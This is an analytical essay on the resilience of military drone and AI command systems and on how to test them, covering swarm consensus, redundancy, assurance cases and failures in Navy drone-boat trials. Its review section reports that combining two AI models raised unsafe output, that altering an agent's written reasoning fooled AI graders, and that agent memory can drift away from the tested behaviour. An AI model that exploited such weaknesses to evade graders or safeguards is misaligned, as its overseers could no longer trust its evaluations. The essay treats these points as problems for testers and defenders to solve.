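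Even if governments respond to each drone loss with restraint, drones may not make war less likely overall. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. Governments may also send drones where they would not send people. Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense, according to *The Remote Revolution*, the Pardee School's account of a talk at Boston University. If one crewed incident has a 10 percent chance of leading to war and drones replace it with four incidents, the total risk falls only if each of the four has less than about a 2.6 percent chance.

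The experiment also tested the loss of a single aircraft, which left the rest of the force able to see and fight. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response if they seriously weakened military operations. An attack that disabled a whole drone fleet by cutting its satellite link would weaken operations that seriously, and the paradox concerns losses of this size. The results are therefore good evidence that a drone shot down over a border is unlikely to start a war, but weak evidence about whether an attack on a shared network would lead to escalation.

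The games also did not vary whether software advised the players. Mishra and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on AI in decision-making could lead to unintended engagements and leave less room for diplomacy. Giving AI advice to some teams and not to others in the same scenario would test this warning.

### Command that can afford to wait

Schneider mainly recommends resilience, so that digital technology improves a force without becoming a weakness that could decide a campaign. The CNAS article also recommends making NATO forces more resilient, but in a way that does not increase Russian fears of a surprise attack.

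Resilience does not reduce the risk of escalation in every crisis. The earlier table is based on the assumption that backups help a force only when the enemy strikes first. If they also protect it from retaliation after its own attack, both losses may fall by the same proportion, such as from 40 and 100 to 24 and 60. The threshold then stays at 0.4, and a government that feels safe from retaliation may take more risks.

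The effect on the opponent is more dependable. If the force can still fight after losing its main network, the opponent gains less by attacking that network first. It would then need a stronger reason to attack, so both sides have less cause to expect one.

Resilience also gives commanders time to find out what has happened, because they can wait for more evidence while they still control their units. In the outage example, they believed there was a 70 percent chance that an attack had begun. If a real attack had a 90 percent chance of bringing further strikes within an hour, an hour without any would lower their estimate to about 19 percent.

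## Designing and testing systems for contested conditions

Designers aim for graceful degradation to keep command working under attack, so that a force loses performance gradually as parts fail instead of stopping altogether. Testers have to check whether the force degrades this way when an opponent is trying to stop it.

### Four routes for an order

Armed forces commonly plan communications in four layers: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The primary route carries normal traffic, and the alternate does nearly the same job by different means. The contingency route is slower but still supports the mission. The emergency route carries only essential messages.

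| Layer | Example for a headquarters | What it can carry | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Satellite broadband | Video, maps and orders | The provider, or an attack on its network |
| Alternate | Mesh radios on vehicles and masts | Positions, orders and a little video | Nearby jamming, or the loss of relays |
| Contingency | High-frequency radio, which bounces off the upper atmosphere | Short text messages | Jamming in its band, or a solar storm |
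| Emergency | A courier | Written orders and memory cards, hours late | Blocked roads, or enemy drones |

The staff can send less with each step down the table. A one-megabit link carries 5,000 vehicle positions in seconds, but a high-frequency radio at 2,400 bits a second needs almost half an hour to send them. Planners have to decide beforehand which messages go first.

The layers help only if they fail separately. If each of the three electronic routes is down 10 percent of the time and they fail independently, all three are down together only 0.1 percent of the time. But if they share a generator that fails 5 percent of the time, the headquarters has to rely on its courier about 50 times as often. A shared frequency band creates the same problem, and so does a shared supplier, as with Starlink and Starshield.

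Communication routes can share some parts that are easy to overlook. Many frequency-hopping radios, for example, take their time from navigation satellites, so jamming the satellite signals can eventually put the radios out of sync. Engineers can look for such links by switching off one generator, mast or time source at a time and recording which routes fail.

Headquarters and the unit also need the same rule for changing routes. A unit might switch to its alternate route after ten minutes without an acknowledged message, then check the primary at the start of each hour. Without a shared rule, headquarters may transmit on one route while the unit listens on another. An intermittent link can cause more confusion than one that has failed completely, because the staff keep trying to use it.

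Extra communication routes cost money and require more training. They sometimes also make a unit easier to detect, since an enemy can pick up a high-frequency transmission from hundreds of kilometres away. A small drone cannot carry four radios, so this approach suits headquarters, ships and relay vehicles better.

### How a swarm can agree despite false messages

The vehicles in a swarm have to agree on decisions such as which one attacks which target. If an enemy captures and reprograms a drone, the drone may send conflicting messages, such as an instruction to attack to one neighbour and an instruction to wait to another. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors.

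Three vehicles cannot solve the problem if one of them is faulty. Suppose A leads and orders B to attack. B checks with C, which reports that A told it to wait. Either A sent different orders or C is misreporting the order it received, and B cannot tell which.

Adding a fourth vehicle, D, solves this. If A is faulty and sends "attack" to B and C but "wait" to D, the three compare their orders, find two for "attack" and one for "wait", and all attack. If D is faulty instead, B and C each still have two reports of "attack" and at most one of "wait".

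In general, without signed messages, *n* vehicles can agree despite *f* faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

A group of ten vehicles can still reach agreement if three are faulty, but a group of nine can tolerate only two. Reaching agreement takes a lot of radio traffic. The original method needs nine messages for one decision among four vehicles and about 3,600 among ten vehicles with three faulty, though later methods need far fewer.

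The classical result assumes that every vehicle can reach every other one directly, that a receiver knows who sent each message, and that messages arrive unaltered within a known time. If some vehicles have to relay messages for others, tolerating *f* faulty vehicles requires at least 2*f* + 1 routes between each pair, with no relay in common. Three faulty vehicles would require seven routes, which few swarms could maintain under jamming.

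Jamming also removes any limit on how long a message can take to arrive, so a vehicle that receives nothing cannot tell whether its neighbour is faulty, destroyed or jammed. Without such a limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the vehicles will reach a joint decision, even if only one of them might fail.

Practical systems are designed to delay decisions rather than make contradictory ones. A swarm of ten that tolerates up to three faulty vehicles can require seven votes for any decision, since those three may never answer. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one shared member is sound and will not vote for two conflicting plans. But if jamming splits the swarm into groups of six and four, neither group can decide anything. A sound vehicle silenced by jamming also counts as one of the three permitted faults.

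Digital signatures stop a captured drone from altering another vehicle's order. They also let a swarm tolerate more faulty members, as long as messages arrive within a known time limit. If jamming can delay messages indefinitely, the swarm again needs 3*f* + 1 vehicles to tolerate *f* faulty ones, even with signatures. A captured drone also has its own signing key, so it can still sign false reports about what it sees.

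If all ten drones use the same image model and see the same decoy, they can agree on the wrong target, so agreement does not make a decision correct. Designers should therefore require agreement only where conflicting actions would be worse than a delay. Two drones that hit the same howitzer waste one drone, so a jammed swarm can accept that risk. Expanding the attack to a new area is more serious, and a swarm that cannot agree on doing so should stay within its existing orders.

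### Hardening each vehicle or buying more

A force with a fixed budget can either harden each vehicle, for instance with better antennas and several navigation methods, or buy more of a cheaper kind. If the aim is to maximize the average number of successes, hardening is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the price of each vehicle.

DroneXL's *US Navy Drone Boat Program Faces Crashes* (2025) reports that Ukraine's remotely controlled sea drones cost $250,000 each, while American drone boats cost several million dollars. The prices are not directly comparable because the US Navy wants boats that move in swarms without human command, as Jeans explains in a Reuters report.

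Suppose $3 million buys either one hardened boat or 12 cheap ones, and the mission succeeds if at least one boat gets through. The success rates below are invented.

| Force | Effect of the enemy's defences | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One hardened boat | It gets through 90 percent of the time | 90% |
| 12 identical cheap boats | Each has an independent 30 percent chance | 99% |
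| 12 identical cheap boats | Jamming stops all of them half the time; otherwise each has a 60 percent chance | 50% |
| Four each of three cheap types | The same, but jamming stops each type independently | 87% |

Each cheap boat has the same 30 percent average chance in all three cases. Having many boats protects well against gunfire, breakdowns and other losses that strike boats one at a time, but does little against a jammer that stops every boat. Mixing types of boat recovers most of the lost protection if the types have different radios and software, but the force then needs more kinds of spare parts and training.

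Cheap boats also need operators and network capacity, which the purchase price doesn't include. But an expensive hardened radio can become outdated within months if the enemy changes its jamming. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the money on parts that every vehicle shares, such as the command network, and to keep the vehicles cheap and varied. How far to take this compromise depends on whether the vehicles tend to fail together, which designers can learn only from testing.

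### What an assurance case has to prove

Engineers justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument is the reasoning that connects those observations to a claim about the system in service.

For example, a navy might claim that a group of boats will keep searching its assigned area for 30 minutes after losing contact with its operator. As evidence, testers switch off the radio link in 40 trials, and the boats keep searching every time. Even under those conditions, 40 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent.

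The argument may be weaker still because the testers turned the link off completely. Real jamming might let one command in five through, and the boats might keep restarting their search. More trials with the switch would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not show how the boats behave when only some commands get through.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) finds that the weak part of the case for AI agents is the argument that they will behave in service as they did in testing. A programme can complete every required test and still have little reason to expect this. The finding bears directly on Agent Network, which the Pentagon has promised to test rigorously.

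### The review of 240 testing practices

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies. They extracted 240 practices, counting each distinct method, measure, template or required procedure. They identified what each practice assumes about the system under test and compared those assumptions with seven properties of AI agents, such as persistent memory. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists found through personal contacts.

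They identified eight assumptions, which fall into four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's behaviour, inputs and connections beforehand | It chooses its own sources and actions, and may gain new tools after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, old results stay valid and the goal stays fixed | It carries memories between sessions and may change its priorities |
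| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send one another text that nobody specified in advance |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | It may act faster than staff can check and change while they are off duty |

Testing each part of a system separately is not enough. In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, although each model alone produced such output less than 3 percent of the time. The attacker chose the combination, so the result does not give a failure rate for military systems.

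The review is limited because Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own and mostly inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. The findings also concern only AI agents, so they provide little information about the simpler tracker in a guided drone.

### A shared picture of the sea

In one of the review's scenarios, an agent maintains a common picture for a group of warships. It combines reports from radar, aircraft, sonar and allies, and decides which source to query when information is missing. The picture carries over from one watch to the next.

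Suppose testers jam one ship's radar to see whether the agent's picture of its surroundings stays accurate. The agent detects the gap and requests data from an aircraft, and the picture stays accurate. The testers still don't know how well the agent copes with jamming alone, because the jamming also led it to use a different source. Without an aircraft, the result might be much worse. This is a failure of specifiability, since the testers could not fix the agent's inputs beforehand.

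The agent's memory then undermines stability. During the night, the agent detects a small vessel near a fishing ground, infers that it is a fishing boat and stores that inference beside the radar track. The officer who takes over at four in the morning cannot tell which details a sensor observed and which the agent inferred, and so has little reason to question the label if the vessel is hostile. This also weakens supervision, even though an officer is watching the screen throughout.

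Nobody has changed the software, so ordinary version control would not trigger a new test. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would return the agent to its tested condition, but it would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

Richard and colleagues suggest recording the source of each item when the agent creates it, which developers seldom do. Engineers can also keep a frozen copy of the certified system and periodically replay real inputs through both the copy and the current version. If the outputs differ, they know that the agent's accumulated memory has changed its behaviour. They must still determine which version is right, since the current one may have learned something useful.

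### Claims that testing can still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. They think narrower claims are possible as the methods mature:

- A bounded mission. Testers certify the agent for a stated role and set of conditions, such as tracking ships in one sea area with at least two working sensors. Makers of self-driving cars do something similar with road types and weather, but an enemy can deliberately create conditions outside the limits.
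- Correct steps as well as a correct answer. Reviewers check which sources the agent consulted and which tools it used, so that a lucky answer does not hide a dangerous method.
- Enforceable limits. Separate software blocks specified actions, such as sending a tasking order without approval, much as a runtime monitor keeps a drone inside its area. A rule such as "follow the commander's intent" is too vague to enforce in this way.
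- Measured variation. Testers repeat the same task many times and report the range of results instead of one score.

Measuring variation can take many runs. If an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. Testers would need roughly 1,000 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 75 percent after an update. They could do that many runs in software but not with ships.

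Using another AI model to grade the runs would save time, but AI graders also have weaknesses. In one study cited by the review, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider AI graders better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying a system.

They also want test evidence to have an expiry date and a named person responsible for it. A change in behaviour, a new sub-agent or a new data source could then reopen the approval, even if the main software stayed the same.

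Perfect predictability is too high a standard for an agent. Human staffs might fail these tests as well, since officers remember earlier events, change their priorities and misunderstand one another, yet armed forces rely on them. But commanders have long experience of how people fail, whereas one update can change every copy of an agent at once. A fairer test is whether a staff does better with the agent than without it, including when an enemy interferes.

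### The boats that stopped

In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which left them adrift and a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported this in *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as relayed in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

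A routine Navy follow-up report said company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings unusual for such a document. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the failures the news agency had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She said test failures were a natural and intentional part of improving Anduril's systems. Her reply was about the company's test record in general. Anduril also published an account of problems with two of its drones and with Lattice.

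Prior is right that developers should find faults in tests. A test that never produces a failure is probably too easy. But "isolated" is a poor description of what happened that night. If each boat had an independent 5 percent chance of a fault, one or two of the 30 would normally stop, and ten or more would stop only about once in a million launches. When many boats stop together, a shared cause, such as the same software or the same bad input, is far more likely than separate faults.

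The designers may have intended the boat to stop. A boat that receives commands it cannot accept is often safer if it idles than if it keeps going without valid ones. But a response that is safe for one boat can be dangerous for a group. In another test off California in 2025, one boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat from a different maker hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to OODA Loop's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*. Testing each boat separately would probably not reveal that danger.

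The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for Navy boats. DroneXL reports that L3Harris stands behind the "safety, integrity, and capability" of its products.

These failures occurred without enemy interference, so they do not show how the boats would cope with jamming or a cyber-attack. But they suggest that the Navy should make the boats reliable in ordinary conditions before it draws conclusions from tests under attack. Otherwise testers may blame a jammer for a fault that would have occurred anyway.

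### What official testers have found

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses major weapons. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers all kinds of weapons, not just uncrewed ones.

| Finding | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 53% |
| Operationally suitable, which includes reliability and training | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
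| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |

The numbers for 2025 are too small to establish a trend. If the true rate of effective systems were still 53 percent, there would be about a one-in-five chance that four or fewer out of 11 would be found effective. The mix of weapons also changes from year to year.

DOT&E attributes the poor survivability results mainly to cyber weaknesses, and lists unreliable networks and immature software among the common problems. It also notes that testers examine cyber threats more often than electromagnetic threats such as jamming. If few jamming failures are reported, that may be partly because jamming is tested less often.

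DOT&E judged 16 of 26 test programmes fully adequate. Shortcomings in the others included limits on test ranges' capabilities and differences between the system tested and the one troops would receive. In some tests, the cyber team was barred from networks or parts of the system. DOT&E's *2024 Executive Summary* had already listed the absence of cyber and electromagnetic threats among the reasons for inadequate testing.

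Part of the problem is equipment. DOT&E wants more radar, GPS and data-link jammers that represent a strong opponent, and ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together. It also wants simulations that can handle successive attacks, and more trained people to play cyber attackers. Since its 2021 report, the office has recommended better imitations of enemy threats for testing a ship's electronic-warfare equipment, but imitations of several demanding threats are still unavailable.

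The Cooperative Engagement Capability, one of the Navy's most important shared networks, shows how long it can take to evaluate a system. It combines radar data from ships and aircraft so that one ship can aim using another's data. Its first version reached full operational capability in 2005. DOT&E still lacks enough data to judge how effective several current ship versions are, and expects the remaining tests to finish in fiscal year 2028. Mechanical problems aboard the cruiser USS Chosin shortened a test in 2025.

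Few public findings show how uncrewed aircraft perform under jamming. Defense-Aerospace's *Alaska Trial Exposes GPS Jamming Vulnerabilities in U.S. Attack Drone Programs* reports weaknesses in American attack drones but gives more detail on the cold than on the jamming. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finalizing Report On Gray Eagle As Lead Aviation Platform For MGUE* describes a forthcoming official assessment of newer military GPS equipment on the Army's Gray Eagle drone.

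In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that staff cuts had also limited the test office's capacity to oversee 173 weapons programmes, according to Legis1. Test officials warned the GAO that more weapons could reach troops with unresolved problems. This is a poor time to reduce independent testing because the Pentagon is trying to field autonomous systems faster.

### What a useful test would include

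A good test needs an opposing team whose goal is to stop the mission. That team should have time to study the force, choose its own methods and change them when the defenders adapt. Scripted outages are easier to repeat, but they rarely reveal which combination of failures matters most.

A drone strike has six dependencies: sensor, position, link, model, computing and operator. If each can be working or disrupted, there are 64 combinations. If only one of these makes the force stop altogether, a combination picked at random has less than a 2 percent chance of being that one, but a capable opponent will look for it.

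Testers also need some planned runs so that they can compare results. Six carefully chosen runs can include every combination of working and disrupted states for any two dependencies, and 12 can do the same for any three. This saves a lot of time but may miss a failure that occurs only when four things go wrong. Richard and colleagues caution that nobody has confirmed that small combinations account for most failures in groups of AI agents.

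Combined failures can start with something minor. The Alaska article describes a drone called Red Dragon whose battery depends on chemical heat pads that last 45 minutes. If jamming delays a launch by an hour, crews may need fresh pads before they can fly. Testing the radio and the battery separately would not reveal this problem.

Testers should measure recovery time from when performance drops, not from when staff notice, until the force can again do an agreed share of its normal work. A computer that restarts after two minutes has not recovered if its map is still six hours out of date. Testers should also record mistaken attacks and missed orders to stop, since a force could otherwise appear to recover quickly by skipping its checks.

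The comparison should include a similar force without the AI. In an invented example, a force with AI completes ten tasks an hour normally and two an hour while its software is down. A force without AI completes six an hour, and the same attack reduces this to five for one hour, so it completes 47 tasks over an eight-hour battle.

If the AI force recovers in three hours, it completes 56 tasks and stays ahead of the other force, despite losing far more to the attack. If recovery takes five hours, it completes only 40 and falls behind. The two forces are equal at about 4.1 hours. A planner therefore can't choose between them based only on the AI force's normal speed, or only on how far that speed drops under attack.

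The conventional force must have trained properly with its own methods. Soldiers who have relied on the software for a year and lose it on the morning of the test will probably do worse than a staff that always works with paper maps. Comparing against a force trained without the software shows whether buying it was worthwhile, while suddenly taking it away from soldiers who normally use it shows how much they have come to depend on it.

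Testers can compare units with and without the AI more fairly by running exercises in pairs. Two units attempt the same mission against the same opposing team, one with the AI and one without, then swap roles on a new mission. If the AI made no difference, the force using it would do better in all of five independent pairs only about 3 percent of the time. Real exercises are not fully independent, because units learn and the opposing team improves, so testers should vary the order.

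Large live exercises are expensive, and powerful jamming can interfere with civilian aircraft and phones. Testers can run thousands of simulated attacks first, then use a few live ones to check the simulation's predictions of performance and recovery. They should also list every method the opposing team was not allowed to use, since the assurance case cannot cover those methods without other evidence.

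Programme managers may resist such a test if one bad result could cost them their funding. A better arrangement would give developers time to fix faults, but require them to repeat the attack that exposed them and let the opposing team try a new one before the system enters service. The test would need repeating after a major software update or a change in enemy tactics.
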